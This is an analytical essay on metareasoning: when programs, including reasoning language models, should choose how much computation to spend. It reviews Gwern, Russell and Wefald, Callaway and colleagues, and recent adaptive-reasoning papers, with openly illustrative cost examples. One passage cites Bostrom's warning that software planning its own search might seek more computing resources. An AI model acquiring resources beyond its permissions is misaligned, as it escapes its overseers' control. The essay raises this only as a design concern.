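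Many of Gwern's examples come from inside neural networks. *Attention* lets a network concentrate its computation on the relevant parts of an input. *Adaptive computation* lets it run for longer on hard inputs than on easy ones. He adds that a network trained only to avoid errors would run for as long as possible on every input, so its designers penalize it for each extra step and it learns to finish sooner. He says the right penalty depends on what the hardware costs and how useful the results are to people. Russell and Wefald's formula contains the same trade-off between the benefit of computation and the time it takes, but the network learns the trade-off in training.

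Gwern supports the claim with an analogy from statistics. In a fixed-sample trial, researchers choose the number of patients before testing a treatment. In a *sequential* trial, they examine the results as they come in and can often stop after a fraction of that number. In a *bandit* problem, a gambler divides plays among several slot machines with unknown payouts. A gambler who shifts towards the machines that have paid well will lose much less than one who decides on all the plays in advance.

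The shop's service could use the same trick. Suppose it settles difficult disputes by making five readings and following the majority, and each reading is right four times in five. It could stop as soon as three verdicts agree, because the remaining readings couldn't change the majority. Every decision would be the same, but the service would need only 3.6 readings on average, saving 27% of the computing.

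Gwern also cites a result from queueing theory. If each customer joins the shorter of two randomly chosen queues, instead of a single random one, the longest expected delay falls dramatically. Adding a third or fourth queue to the choice helps comparatively little. If AI tools behave the same way, a selector with only two procedures to choose from might capture most of the available gain, though the queueing result doesn't establish this.

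Choosing what to compute resembles a sequential trial more than a bandit problem. Hay and colleagues point out that each trial in a bandit problem is a real action with consequences. A gambler avoids a machine that looks poor because each play on it loses money, whereas simulating a poor move uses only computing time, usually the same amount as simulating a good one. Bandit methods therefore explore unpromising options too little when programs use them to control computing, and they include no rule for stopping. Hay and colleagues built selection rules from the value of information, and these did better than bandit-based rules in one-off decisions and in the game of Go.

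Gwern's examples support runtime self-direction in general more than runtime metareasoning. "Stop when three verdicts agree" is a compiled control rule, and so is a stopping habit that a network learned in training. Neither requires the tool to estimate the value of another computation at run time.

### The superset argument

Gwern also offers what he calls a "trivial proof" that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can act as a tool by taking no action except reporting its answer, and it can do better than a tool when other actions help.

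The same reasoning applies to control over computing. Let F be the set of fixed procedures, and let D be a larger set that contains all of them along with programs that choose their own computation. The best program in D can't be worse than the best in F:

$$\max_{\pi \in D} V(\pi) \ge \max_{\pi \in F} V(\pi).$$

This is true, but once V includes the cost of computing, the best program in D may be one of the fixed procedures. A designer wants to know whether a program with a working selector beats the best program without one. Even when such a program uses none of its options, it does worse than the fixed procedure because of the cost of running the selector. The shop's four-cent selector lost money in this way even though it never made a mistake.

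The argument is sound if control uses no resources. It then follows the same logic as the benefit term in the value-of-computation formula, where a result that the program may ignore can't have negative expected value. But the resources used to get the result can make the total negative, and so can the resources used by a selector.

Gwern himself attaches two conditions, either of which can fail: the agent must have enough data to learn when to stop acting, and a long enough future to make exploring worthwhile. With the shop's earlier figures, a selector that costs nothing but misjudges a third of the easy questions and a third of the hard ones earns 40.9 cents a question, slightly less than the 41 cents from giving every question the short run. Trying the long run on 1,000 random questions to find out where it helps would cost the shop $36 more than giving them the short run. Even if the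 shop then had a faultless selector that cost a tenth of a cent per question, it would need about 1,160 further questions to recover the money. A busy shop would receive that many in a day or two, but a small one might change its products first.

Gwern acknowledges most of this. He writes that self-directed systems are harder to build, may need much more computing to train, and use up data learning to handle their extra flexibility. But he claims that they do better in the long run, by a margin that probably grows with hardware and data sets. This is a prediction about resource use and scale, so the superset argument can't settle it. He also lists a dissenting work, Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which argues that narrow tools will win economically despite the benefits of agency.

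### Control over computing and agency in the world

Gwern's list of useful "actions" ranges from attention inside a network to experiments in the physical world. He sees a series of layers between an algorithm and its environment rather than a sharp boundary, and thinks a system can do more as it controls more of those layers. But a designer can give a program control over its computing without giving it agency in the world, or the reverse.

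A chess program that manages its own clock might search for two seconds before an obvious recapture and for forty in a complicated position, then display a move for a person to play. It controls only its own computing. By contrast, a robot's neural network might read the camera fifty times a second and set the speed of each motor, using exactly the same arithmetic every time. This network doesn't control how much it computes, but it does control a machine that can knock someone over.

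| | Same computation every time | Program chooses its computation |
|---|---|---|
| **Only reports an answer** | Postcode reader of fixed size | Chess program that manages its clock |
| **Acts in the world** | Robot driven by a fixed policy | Planetary rover that chooses between planning and driving |

The rover example comes from *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lin, 2015). A sandstorm is approaching, and the rover will choose a better route if it plans for longer, but planning uses power and the storm gets closer in the meantime. Lin's model treats planning as one of the rover's actions, and the world keeps changing while the rover plans, so the program has to weigh planning and driving together. The customer service program doesn't have to do this, as long as a few seconds' delay makes no difference to the customer.

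Schut and Wooldridge's chess example in *The control of reasoning in resource-bounded agents* fits this separation. Choosing an opening move is object-level reasoning, and deciding whether that choice is worth thinking about is metareasoning. The program can do both without moving a piece.

So the efficiency argument supports letting the shop's service decide whether to make a long run, but it gives no reason to let the service issue refunds without approval. Gwern's economic argument is relevant to approval. He notes that if a human supervisor accounts for half the time a decision takes, faster software can never make the process more than twice as fast. But that argument is about the time supervision takes, and it would apply equally to a fixed procedure.

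Some computations do involve systems outside the program. Fetching a customer's order history queries a database, and a search engine may charge for each request. Gwern also quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warning that software that can plan its own search might produce a plan to acquire more computing resources. So it matters which options the selector has. A clock manager that can only continue or stop cannot carry out such a plan, but a program with a payment card and permission to rent servers might.

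### The cost of deciding how to decide

Estimating the value of a computation is itself a computation, so a program might first have to compute whether the estimate is worth making, and before that whether this check is worth making, and so on without end. *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (Thorstad 2022) treats this regress as one of the best-known paradoxes in the field. Lin describes it as an engineering problem. Once metareasoning takes a noticeable amount of time, the program has to divide its time between metareasoning and planning, which is another metareasoning problem.

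Even a single level of metareasoning can be too hard to do exactly. In *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, Conitzer and Sandholm proved that three basic versions are at least NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. One of these is dividing a fixed amount of time among tasks when the program can predict exactly how much each will benefit. Lin showed that optimal metareasoning is at most polynomially harder than the planning it controls, but setting up the problem may involve running the planner to the end, which uses the computation that metareasoning is meant to save. Conitzer and Sandholm say that their results are not an argument against metareasoning, and both papers suggest approximation.

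Approximation can also end the regress. The designer can put a rule that takes little computation at the top, and the program runs it without first computing whether to do so. The rule won't be optimal, but it only has to save more computation than it uses. Horvitz took this approach in his thesis, *Computation and Action Under Bounded Resources*, where analyses that need little computation control, in real time, reasoning that needs much more.

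Each added level of checking has much less money at stake than the one below it. Suppose that in the refund dispute the service spends a tenth of a cent estimating whether a 10-cent reading is worth it. A further check on whether to make that estimate could save at most a tenth of a cent, so if it cost as much as the estimate, it could never save more than it cost.

A top level that uses little computing is useful only if rough estimates are good enough. *Rational Value of Information Estimation for Measurement Selection* (Tolpin and Shimony, 2010) provides some evidence that they are. A program may have to estimate the value of information many times in a single run, and Tolpin and Shimony report that a rough estimate is frequently sufficient. In their case study, where a program chose which measurements to take before acting, rough estimates saved a significant amount of computing with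 little loss of reward.

Lin's approximation assumes at each step that the program will do no more planning after the next bout. This short-sighted assumption makes programs stop planning too early, but Lin's program makes a new estimate at every step, so it can return to planning after it has acted. Later planning cannot take back a refund that a service has already sent, however. Lin tested the method on several artificial planning problems and found that it did best where metareasoning could help most.

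Philosophers have taken a similar approach. *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* reviews replies to the regress, one of which is to judge behaviour by the deliberation that produced it, without requiring the behaviour itself to be the best available. Another reply, Icard's, is to assess the whole program from outside.

A program whose top level uses little computation is not metalevel rational in Good's sense, because it will sometimes choose the wrong computation. It may still be bounded-optimal if no better program fits on the machine. Using a simple top level also makes the two designs more alike, because the metareasoning program estimates the value of each computation at run time but does so by a method that somebody chose before the first input arrived.

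## The middle position: control rules settled before use

A designer can do most of the estimating before the program goes into service and store the result as a compiled control rule. The argument for this middle position is that the program could get most of the benefit of choosing what to compute while spending very little computation on the choice.

Preparing control rules before use is an idea about as old as metareasoning in AI. According to Russell and Subramanian, Russell and Wefald published a general method in 1989 for doing parts of the metareasoning in advance, so that a program could quickly estimate how a computation would affect its planned action. In Furcy's summary of Russell and Wefald's later book, *compilation* means converting one kind of knowledge into another that yields the same decisions faster. The most compiled agents react using rules that match directly against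 what they sense.

Gershman, Horvitz and Tenenbaum (2015), in *Computational rationality*, count both live reflection and policies computed offline as metareasoning. Their example of live reflection is a system for emergency medicine that keeps narrowing the bounds on an important fact about the patient's condition. As it does so, it recalculates the value of narrowing them further, given the danger of delay, and recommends a treatment when that value reaches zero. They also describe programs that solve parts of a problem beforehand and store the results as fast reflexes.

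The disputed refund from the last section is simple enough to compile by hand. Let p be the chance that the customer's claim is false. Paying is worth 0 cents and refusing is worth 160p − 100 cents, so without more information the service should refuse when p is above 62.5%. If reading the order record could change the decision, the service can expect 68p − 20 cents after the reading, before subtracting its cost. At 10 cents, a reading is worthwhile only when p is between 44% and 76%. The designer can therefore store these two limits instead of the formulas. Below 44% the service pays, above 76% it refuses, and in between it reads the record. If the shop already has a rough value of p for each customer, the amount of computing varies by customer, even though the selector only compares p with two limits.

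The stored limits are right only for the price and stakes the designer assumed. If the price of a reading falls to 5 cents, the range should widen to 37–82%. A service with the old limits would refuse as soon as one verdict had raised p to 80%, and it would earn 9.0 cents a dispute instead of 9.7. Doubling both sums at stake has the same effect on the range as halving the price, so the designer could store a pair of limits for each ratio of price to stakes. But every extra condition takes memory to store and time to match. According to Furcy's summary, Russell and Wefald's answer was to compile approximately, so that rough rules fire at once as defaults and more precise ones override them if there is time.

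### The metalevel decision process

The algebra for the refund dispute was short because one number describes the dispute's state. For harder problems, researchers use a *Markov decision process*, a standard model of choosing a sequence of actions when what happens next depends only on the current state and action. The states normally describe the world, but Hay and colleagues used a version called the *metalevel* decision process, in which the states describe the program's own computation.

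| Part | In general | In the refund dispute |
|---|---|---|
| State | What the program believes so far | The chance that the claim is false |
| Actions | Run one of the computations, or stop | Make a reading, or stop |
| Transitions | How each possible result changes the beliefs | A verdict against the customer moves 50% to 80% |
| Reward for computing | Minus the cost of the computation | −10 cents |
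| Reward for stopping | Expected value of the decision that now looks best | The better of 0 and 160p − 100 cents |

A *policy* assigns an action to every state. Its total reward is the value of the final decision minus the cost of all the computing that led to it, which is Icard's U − C for a single input. The best policy satisfies

$$W(b) = \max\Big\{ r(b,\text{stop}),\ \max_c \big( \mathbb{E}[W(b')] - \text{cost}(c) \big) \Big\},$$

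where W(b) is the most that the program can expect from state b onwards, and b′ is the state after computation c. If there is a limit on the number of computations, a designer can solve this equation backwards. In the states where the program has used up its allowance it has to stop, so their values are easy to calculate. Those values give the best action in every state one step earlier, and so on back to the start. The result is a table with an action for each state, and it looks as many steps ahead as the limit allows. A program that looks up its next action in this table has a fully compiled control rule.

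The table can be too large to compute exactly. In *Learning to select computations*, Frederick Callaway and colleagues could solve a set of small planning problems exactly only for plans of two or three steps. Longer plans would have taken well over six hours.

So they learned a rule instead. They start from the fact that a computation's value, before costs, normally lies between two quantities that are easier to calculate. The lower one is the myopic value. The upper one is the value of learning the whole truth. Because the whole truth may include a great deal that the best program would never look into, they add a third quantity, the value of knowing everything relevant to this particular computation. Their estimate mixes all three and subtracts a cost:

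$$\widehat{\text{VOC}} = w_1\,\text{VOI}_1 + w_2\,\text{VPI} + w_3\,\text{VPI}_{\text{sub}} - w_4\,\text{cost}.$$

VOI₁ is the myopic value, VPI the value of perfect information, and VPI_sub the value of perfect information about the relevant part. The first three weights add up to one. The fourth is at least one, because starting a line of computation often commits the program to more computation later. That leaves three free parameters to learn. A search procedure tests different weights on thousands of simulated decisions and keeps the set with the highest payoff after costs.

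The extra terms are there to stop the program giving up too early, as the myopic rule did in the refund dispute at 2 cents a reading, after one verdict in the customer's favour. The myopic value of the next reading is zero before costs, but knowing the truth would be worth 12 cents. With w₁ and w₂ at one half and w₄ at 2, the estimate is 0 + 6 − 4 = 2 cents, so the service reads on. (These weights are only for illustration, and the third quantity drops out because there is just one thing to find out.)

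### What the learned weights achieved

Callaway and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of artificial problem. In one, the program had to predict which of two outcomes would occur, and could first gather up to 29 pieces of evidence, with a penalty for each. The learned rule scored at most 5.2% below the best possible policy, with the largest gap at the lowest penalty. It beat the myopic rule by 20% on average at penalties where more than one piece of evidence was worth gathering.

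Another problem resembled a row of slot machines on which the program could simulate plays before making a real one. Averaged over different numbers of machines and different penalties for simulating, the learned rule scored 0.654, compared with 0.660 for the best possible policy, 0.60 for the myopic rule and 0.20 for simulating as much as possible. Callaway and colleagues also trained a neural network to pick computations directly from the state, without the three quantities. It scored 0.58 despite more than five times as much practice. In the planning problems small enough to solve exactly, the learned rule reached 98.4% of the best score.

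These comparisons of a learned rule with the true optimum are the closest thing to direct evidence for the middle position. Russell and Subramanian had complained that there was no reason to think earlier approximations of this kind were optimal in any sense. But such comparisons are possible only in toy problems, where somebody can compute the optimum.

Callaway and colleagues also simulated a more realistic case and counted the time spent choosing. A tornado is approaching, and an official has 24 hours to decide which of 10 or 30 cities to evacuate. Evacuating a city carries a penalty of 1, and failing to evacuate one that the storm hits carries a penalty of 20. A supercomputer can simulate the storm's effect on one city at a time, and each simulation takes between 15 minutes and 16 hours. The learned rule took 1 to 3 milliseconds to choose the next city to simulate. Even when they allowed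 3.6 seconds per choice, the time spent choosing displaced at most one simulation, and in every setting they tried, the rule did better than spreading the simulations evenly. An even spread is a weak baseline, though, because an official with a map would presumably simulate the cities in the storm's path first.

This rule is only partly compiled. The designer settles the weights before use, but the program still calculates the three quantities for each possible computation, in whatever state it has reached. By the definitions used here, it does runtime metareasoning with a formula learned in advance. The best weights also depend on the cost per computation. When Callaway and colleagues fitted the formula to the exact values in the prediction problem, the best fit at the lowest cost per computation relied mainly on the value of perfect information and multiplied the cost by 4.5. When each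 computation cost 100 times more, the best fit was the myopic value minus the cost. A program that reads the current cost per computation will respond when it changes, but may need new weights to respond well.

Researchers are still moving work in both directions between training and use. In *Think Fast! Learning to Control Online Reasoning in Stochastic Environments*, Budd, Lacerda and Hawes (2026) train an agent to decide when, where and how to think while it acts, and report that it beats several baselines on two families of problems.

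### One choice at the start of an answer

The natural unit of computing for language models is the *token*, the word or piece of a word that they produce at each step. Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, and the operator pays for every token of it. De Sabbata and colleagues (2024) used the value of computation to train these models, with a reward that balances how much reasoning improves the answer against what it costs.

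In *Learning When to Think*, Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026) reduce the control rule to a single token at the start of each response. The token selects one of three modes: answer at once, reason briefly or reason at length. The same network, small by current standards at 1.5 billion parameters, picks the mode and solves the problem.

In training, the model writes eight answers to each mathematics problem, and the training algorithm makes the choices in the better answers more likely. A correct answer earns up to 1.3 points in the quickest mode and up to 1.2 in the brief mode, but both rewards shrink with every token. A correct answer in the long mode always earns 1 point. The quickest mode therefore gives the highest reward for correct answers of up to about 800 tokens, the brief mode for those from about 800 to about 3,000, and the long mode for longer ones. Answers longer than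 1,024 tokens in the quickest mode, or 3,000 in the brief mode, count as wrong.

The limits are needed because the model tends to settle on a single mode. If one mode has a slight advantage early on, the model picks it more often, so training reinforces it more, and the model soon stops using the others. Kassenaar and colleagues counter this by forcing the model to try every mode at first, and later by adjusting the training signal against whichever mode it overuses. An earlier version with two modes still collapsed to one on a number puzzle called Countdown. The model's correct solutions were short at both levels of difficulty, and more tokens did not help it solve the puzzles it failed. Choosing between modes had no benefit there, so a fixed procedure was the right outcome of training.

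On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, training cut the three-mode model's average response by 41%, from 4,796 tokens to 2,811. Accuracy fell from 0.796 to 0.782. (Another table in the paper puts the untrained model at 0.807, which would make the loss larger.) The model used the long mode mostly on problems that the test's creators had rated hard, although it never saw those ratings.

A fairer test compares the three-mode model with fixed procedures that had the same training. Kassenaar and colleagues trained one model that always reasons briefly, which scored 0.727 with 2,030 tokens, and one that always reasons at length, which scored 0.802 with 4,507. Sending each problem to one of these two at random, in proportions that averaged 2,810 tokens, would score 0.751 on average. The three-mode model scored 0.782, so looking at the problem before choosing a mode raised the score by about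 0.03. Random allocation would need about 3,850 tokens per problem to reach 0.782.

*Efficiently Learning To Reason or Not to Reason*, by Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), goes further and trains only the first choice, whether to write out reasoning at all. Their method, root-token policy optimization (RPO), begins with ordinary fine-tuning on answers with and without written reasoning. The model then answers each of about 1,000 training problems 16 times, eight times in each style, and the algorithm adjusts only the token that selects the style, depending on how many of the eight answers in each style were right. At run time the model skips the reasoning if it gives that style a probability above some threshold.

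Kim and colleagues claim that RPO takes about 2% of the training compute of earlier methods. They calculated this figure rather than measuring it. For a model with 8 billion parameters, they estimate that RPO takes 10,241 units of compute (10^15 arithmetic operations each) and that AdaptThink, an earlier method that trains on whole answers, takes 522,240. But the calculation assumes 8,000 fine-tuning examples for RPO, the number they used for a lighter kind of training that updates few parameters. Their main experiments used 40,000 examples, which by the same arithmetic would take about 34,800 units, or 7% of AdaptThink's compute.

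Most of RPO's saving comes from using fewer problems, not from training a single token. The model still has to write every answer in full before anyone can tell whether it was right, so skipping the other tokens removes only the second stage, in which the algorithm traces back how each token should change. That cuts the computation in this part of training by two thirds, whereas using 1,000 problems instead of AdaptThink's 40,000 cuts it by a factor of 40. Kim and colleagues have better evidence for the single token from a comparison at equal compute on MATH500. Training on whole answers left the model reasoning on 90% of problems and getting 80.8% right, while one version of RPO reasoned on 43% and got 80.4% right. With its full training run, AdaptThink is more accurate, averaging 56.5% on two mathematics tests to RPO's 51.3%, though Kim and colleagues took its scores from the original paper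 rather than rerunning it.

RPO does less well when compared with random allocation. On three mathematics tests, Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, averages 78.6% with 11,970 tokens if it always reasons, and 43.4% with 3,308 if it never does. Reasoning on a random 68% of problems would use 9,202 tokens and score about 67%. After RPO, the model used the same number of tokens and scored 62%. Random allocation would also have done slightly better on a smaller model from the same family, but RPO did better by about four points on a third model, Exaone4-1.2B. One likely reason for the weaker results is that the training reward counts right answers, with a slight bonus for the short style, but ignores the length of each long answer. The model can therefore learn to reason on just the problems where reasoning runs longest. A control rule that depends on the input can evidently do worse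 than random choice if its designer trains it on the wrong measure of token use.

### Who can claim these systems

A defender of fixed programs can point out that none of the language models deliberates about its own computation. The designer did the metareasoning, training stored the result in the network, and the finished program produces a mode token in the same way as any other token. A defender of metareasoning can reply that the amount of computation follows an estimate of its value, as she wanted, and that it matters little when someone made the estimate. Both descriptions are accurate. Gershman and colleagues' usage fits the second better, while bounded optimality does not depend on the choice between them.

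It's more informative to ask what each system would do if the price of computing doubled.

| System | Settled before use | Done during the run | If the price doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund rule | Two limits | Compares a chance with the limits | No change until someone recalculates the limits |
| Callaway and colleagues | Weights in a formula | Estimates the value of each computation | Computes less, with weights tuned to the old price |
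| Kassenaar and colleagues | The network that picks a mode | Produces one token | No change until someone retrains the network |
| Kim and colleagues | The network and a threshold | Compares a probability with the threshold | No change until someone moves the threshold |

These designs differ only in how much of the work is done in advance and how much at runtime, so it isn't worth arguing about which camp they belong to. A policy that replaces search altogether is a separate case, because it also compiles the problem-solving that the control rule was supposed to manage. Two disagreements remain, and both affect what a designer should build.

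One question is how much of the input the rule should use. The language models choose once, from the question alone, while Callaway and colleagues' program chooses again after every computation, using the results so far. In the refund dispute at 5 cents a reading, choosing again after each result would gain the shop at most 0.7 cents. The gain would be larger where early results are a good guide to whether to continue. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't learn how long to reason or when to stop. A rule that also divides one budget among several questions needs still more input, since the right amount for one question then depends on the others. Each addition makes the rule harder to learn. The neural network that Callaway and colleagues trained without any guiding quantities shows how easily a flexible rule can perform worse than a crude one.

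The other disagreement is about inputs unlike those the designer prepared for. Kassenaar and colleagues tried their model, without retraining, on GSM8K, a set of school word problems easier than any it had trained on. Tokens fell by 76%, from 1,930 to 459, but accuracy also fell, from 0.831 to 0.781. Whether that is a good trade depends on how many tokens a right answer is worth. If it is worth 50,000, the stored rule is acceptable on MATH500, where an operator should prefer the three-mode model, but too sparing on GSM8K, where the untrained model is the better choice. On AIME, a much harder competition, the three-mode model sensibly reasoned at length on nearly every problem and saved only 13% of tokens.

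Kim and colleagues trained a control rule on mathematics and tested it on programming and science. With the rule, Qwen3-8B scored 35.4% on the programming problems and 55.4% on the science questions, compared with 49.5% and 58.8% when it always reasoned. They warn that such a rule can be brittle in deployment, and suggest choosing the threshold separately for each kind of data.

A program that estimates values live would handle some of these changes better. If the price or the sum at stake moves outside the range the designer imagined, the program puts the new number into its formula and gets a sensible answer. But live estimates also depend on what somebody learned beforehand. The refund service assumes that a reading is right four times in five. If a new kind of fraud makes readings right only half the time, both the formula and the stored limits will still call for them. Callaway and colleagues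 list a similar weakness in their method, which assumes that the program has an exact model of how its computations work.

The shop could watch for this by checking how often two independent readings agree. Readings that are each right 80% of the time should agree 68% of the time, while readings no better than guesses would agree only half the time. A few hundred double readings would show the difference, at 10 cents for each extra reading. The check would work equally well with either design, but a person would have to correct the stored limits, whereas a program that estimates live could put the new accuracy into its formula.

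## When choosing the computation for each input pays for itself

A selector uses some computation on every input, whether it compares a number with stored limits or estimates values afresh. Whether it is worth using depends on how much the inputs differ and how much computation it takes to tell them apart. A designer can work this out before building the selector if she has a sample of past inputs on which to try each procedure.

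### The break-even condition

Let v_i be the net value of running procedure i on an input, which is the worth of the answer minus the cost of the computing. The selector observes a signal s, such as the length of a message or the output of a classifier, and runs the procedure with the highest expected net value given s. If observing the signal and choosing costs c_sel, the selector's gain over the best fixed procedure is

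$$G = \mathbb{E}_s\Big[\max_i \mathbb{E}[v_i \mid s]\Big] - \max_i \mathbb{E}[v_i] - c_{\text{sel}}.$$

This is the formula for the value of a computation, with the signal in place of the computation's result. A metareasoning program applies the formula to each input, while the designer applies it once to the whole stream of inputs.

If we ignore the resources the selector uses, the gain from choosing a procedure for each input is never negative, and it is zero if the same procedure is best for every value of the signal. Russell and Subramanian's theorem that a single procedure is best under a fixed time cost covers the case with no usable signal.

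A selector is useful only if inputs differ in how much they benefit from more computing, and a difference in difficulty is not enough. Suppose a classifier separates hard questions from easy ones perfectly, but a long run fails on almost all the hard questions too. The short run is then best for both kinds, and the shop should not pay for the classifier. The same problem arose with the language model trained on Countdown puzzles, where extra tokens didn't help it solve the puzzles it failed.

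The formula becomes simpler with two procedures and two kinds of input. Let h be the share of hard inputs, A the loss from running the costly procedure on an easy input, and B the loss from running the cheap one on a hard input. If neither loss is negative, a selector that sorts perfectly gains

$$G = \min\{(1-h)A,\; hB\} - c_{\text{sel}}.$$

A program that always runs the costly procedure loses A on every easy input, and one that always runs the cheap procedure loses B on every hard input. Without a selector, the designer would install whichever program loses less overall, so a selector can save at most that smaller loss. In the shop's original example, A was 8.5 cents, B was 16 cents and 20% of questions were hard, so the smaller loss was 0.2 × 16 = 3.2 cents a question, which is the limit found earlier for the cost of sorting.

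### A service where the costly run is the default

Suppose a software company answers technical questions from engineers, and a right answer is worth 100 cents. The company has a cheap procedure that costs 1 cent and a costly one that costs 10. Four questions in five are easy. (These figures are made up as well.)

| | Cheap procedure | Costly procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Right on easy questions | 95% | 97% |
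| Right on hard questions | 20% | 80% |
| Net value on an easy question | 94¢ | 87¢ |
| Net value on a hard question | 19¢ | 70¢ |
| Net value if used on everything | 79.0¢ | 83.6¢ |

The best fixed procedure is the costly one. Perfect selection would earn 0.8 × 94 + 0.2 × 70 = 89.2 cents, which is 5.6 cents more per question. The shop's selector was useful because it found the few questions worth a long run, whereas this one is useful because it takes easy questions away from the costly procedure. Each easy question moved saves 9 cents of computing and gives up 2 cents' worth of accuracy. If the selector costs more than 5.6 cents a question, the company should do without it.

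A free selector can also lose money if it makes too many mistakes and the program still follows it. Sending an easy question to the costly procedure loses 7 cents, and sending a hard one to the cheap procedure loses 51. If the selector misjudges the same fraction e of both kinds, its gain is 5.6 − 15.8e cents, which is negative when e exceeds about 35%. Finding out whether the selectors in language models do better than this requires measuring them.

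The two mistakes differ so much in cost that the designer shouldn't simply minimise their number. A selector that classifies every hard question correctly but gets half the easy ones wrong is mistaken on about 40% of all questions, yet it gains 2.8 cents. If it instead classifies every easy question correctly but gets half the hard ones wrong, it is mistaken on only about 10% but gains 0.5 cents.

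If the signal gives a probability instead of a label, the program should run the costly procedure whenever the chance that a question is hard exceeds 7/58, or about 12%. With no signal the chance is 20%, so the costly procedure is the best default. A signal helps only if it sometimes lowers that chance below 12%. When a selector mislabels 35% of easy questions and 35% of hard ones, a question labelled easy has an almost exactly 12% chance of being hard, so following the label gains almost nothing.

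The mix of questions matters as much as the selector's accuracy:

| Share of hard questions | Best fixed procedure | Gain from free, perfect selection |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | Cheap | 1.0¢ |
| 12% | About equal | 6.2¢ |
| 20% | Costly | 5.6¢ |
| 50% | Costly | 3.5¢ |

A selector is worth at most 6.2 cents a question, whatever the mix of easy and hard questions. If only 2% of questions are hard, even a free selector helps only if it misclassifies fewer than 13% of each kind, because there are so many easy questions to get wrong. A company with that mix would do better to run the cheap procedure on every question and accept that it will fail on most of the hard ones.

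The program can also choose after seeing the cheap procedure's answer. Suppose it always runs the cheap procedure, checks the answer, and runs the costly procedure only if the answer is wrong. If the check is free and faultless, and the costly procedure never fails where the cheap one succeeds, this earns 90.6 cents a question. That is more than perfect sorting earns, even though the program pays for both procedures on 20% of the questions. Sorting by difficulty earns less because it leaves the cheap procedure's mistakes on easy questions uncorrected and spends 10 cents on some hard questions that the cheap procedure would have got right. The company could therefore pay up to 7 cents a question for a perfect check, compared with 5.6 cents for a perfect sorter. A real check will miss some wrong answers and reject some right ones, and on many questions checking an answer takes as much work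 as producing it.

Questions can also differ in how much a right answer is worth. Suppose the company can't tell hard questions from easy ones, but a right answer is worth 20 cents to half its customers and 180 cents to the rest. The average is still 100 cents, so the two fixed procedures earn what they did before. Running the cheap procedure for the first group and the costly one for the second earns 86.7 cents, a gain of 3.1 cents, and the selector needs only the customer's account type. Such a selector may pay for itself where one that predicts difficulty doesn't, because the account type is already in the company's records.

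### What happens when the price of computing changes

It would be natural to expect that the more expensive computing is, the more a company has to gain by rationing it. This is true only up to a point. Suppose every computing price in the example is multiplied by a factor k, so that the cheap procedure costs k cents and the costly one 10k. Running the costly procedure on an easy question now loses 9k − 2 cents, which rises with the price. Running the cheap procedure on a hard question loses 60 − 9k cents, which falls. A perfect selector recovers the smaller of the two losses, after weighting each by how common that kind of question is, so its gain first rises and then falls:

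$$G(k) = \begin{cases} 7.2k - 1.6 & \text{for } 0.22 \le k \le 1.51 \\ 12 - 1.8k & \text{for } 1.51 \le k \le 6.67 \end{cases}$$

Outside this range the gain is zero. When k is below 0.22, the company should run the costly procedure on every question, since even on easy questions the added accuracy is worth 2 cents, more than the extra computing costs. When k is above 6.67, it should run the cheap procedure on every question, because even the 60 points of accuracy that the costly procedure adds on a hard question are worth less than the extra computing costs.

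| Price factor k | Always cheap | Always costly | Perfect selection | Gain if selecting is free | Gain if selecting takes 1 unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 79.9¢ | 92.6¢ | 92.6¢ | 0¢ | −0.1¢ |
| 0.5 | 79.5¢ | 88.6¢ | 90.6¢ | 2.0¢ | 1.5¢ |
| 1 | 79.0¢ | 83.6¢ | 89.2¢ | 5.6¢ | 4.6¢ |
| 1.5 | 78.5¢ | 78.6¢ | 87.8¢ | 9.2¢ | 7.7¢ |
| 3 | 77.0¢ | 63.6¢ | 83.6¢ | 6.6¢ | 3.6¢ |
| 8 | 72.0¢ | 13.6¢ | 72.0¢ | 0¢ | −8.0¢ |

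The last column is for a selector that does as much computing as the cheap procedure, so its own cost rises with the price. It gains money only when k is between about 0.26 and 4.29. The selector's cost lowers the top of the range much more than it raises the bottom, because each use costs several cents at the top. A selector that takes 3 units pays for itself only when k is between 0.38 and 2.5, and one that takes more than about 6.1 units never does at any price. Mistakes also narrow the range. A selector that takes 1 unit and misjudges a fifth of the inputs of each kind gains money only when k is between 0.72 and 2.56.

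Only the ratio of prices to the value of a right answer matters here, so the range can also be expressed in terms of that value. At the original prices, even perfect, free selection helps only if a right answer is worth between 15 and 450 cents. Below that range, the expensive procedure isn't worth using on any question, and above it, it is worth using on every question.

Higher computing prices can therefore make a selector more valuable to one company and less valuable to another. If prices double, the software company's gain from a perfect selector rises from 5.6 to 8.4 cents, while the shop's falls from 3.2 to 1.4 cents. The shop's answers are worth less, so at today's prices it already gives every question the short run, and doubling the price makes a long run worthwhile less often. The shop would gain most from a selector if the price fell by 40%.

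### How general the middle band is

Some of this holds for any two procedures. Suppose the costly procedure costs x more than the cheap one on every input, and let D be the improvement in the answer's expected worth from using it, given the signal. Before the selector's cost, the gain is

$$G(x) = \mathbb{E}[\max(D - x,\, 0)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[D] - x,\, 0).$$

The gain is largest when x equals the average of D, the price at which the designer would be indifferent between the two fixed procedures. At that price, the gain is half the average distance of D from its mean. In the example, D is 2 cents on easy questions and 60 on hard ones, with a mean of 13.6. Its average distance from the mean is 18.6 cents, so the peak gain is 9.3 cents. The gain disappears when x is below the smallest value of D or above the largest. Those limits depend on the made-up figures, and if inputs vary gradually instead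 of falling into two kinds, the gain tapers off towards each limit.

The lower edge exists only because the costly procedure is at least slightly better on easy questions. Some procedures do worse when they run for longer, perhaps because a model replaces a right answer with a wrong one. If the costly procedure got only 93% of easy questions right, a selector would gain 1.6 cents even with free computing, because it would prevent errors as well as save money. A selector that cost nothing to run would then be useful however little computing cost.

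The upper edge depends on the company having to answer every question. If it can decline questions at no cost, a selector also helps in a second range of prices. When k is above 20, a cheap run on a hard question costs more than the 20 cents it is expected to earn, so the company should answer only the easy questions. Free and perfect sorting then helps until k reaches 95, when even easy questions aren't worth a cheap run. Each further option can create another such range. Once the price is high enough, though, the best program does nothing, so a selector can't improve on it.

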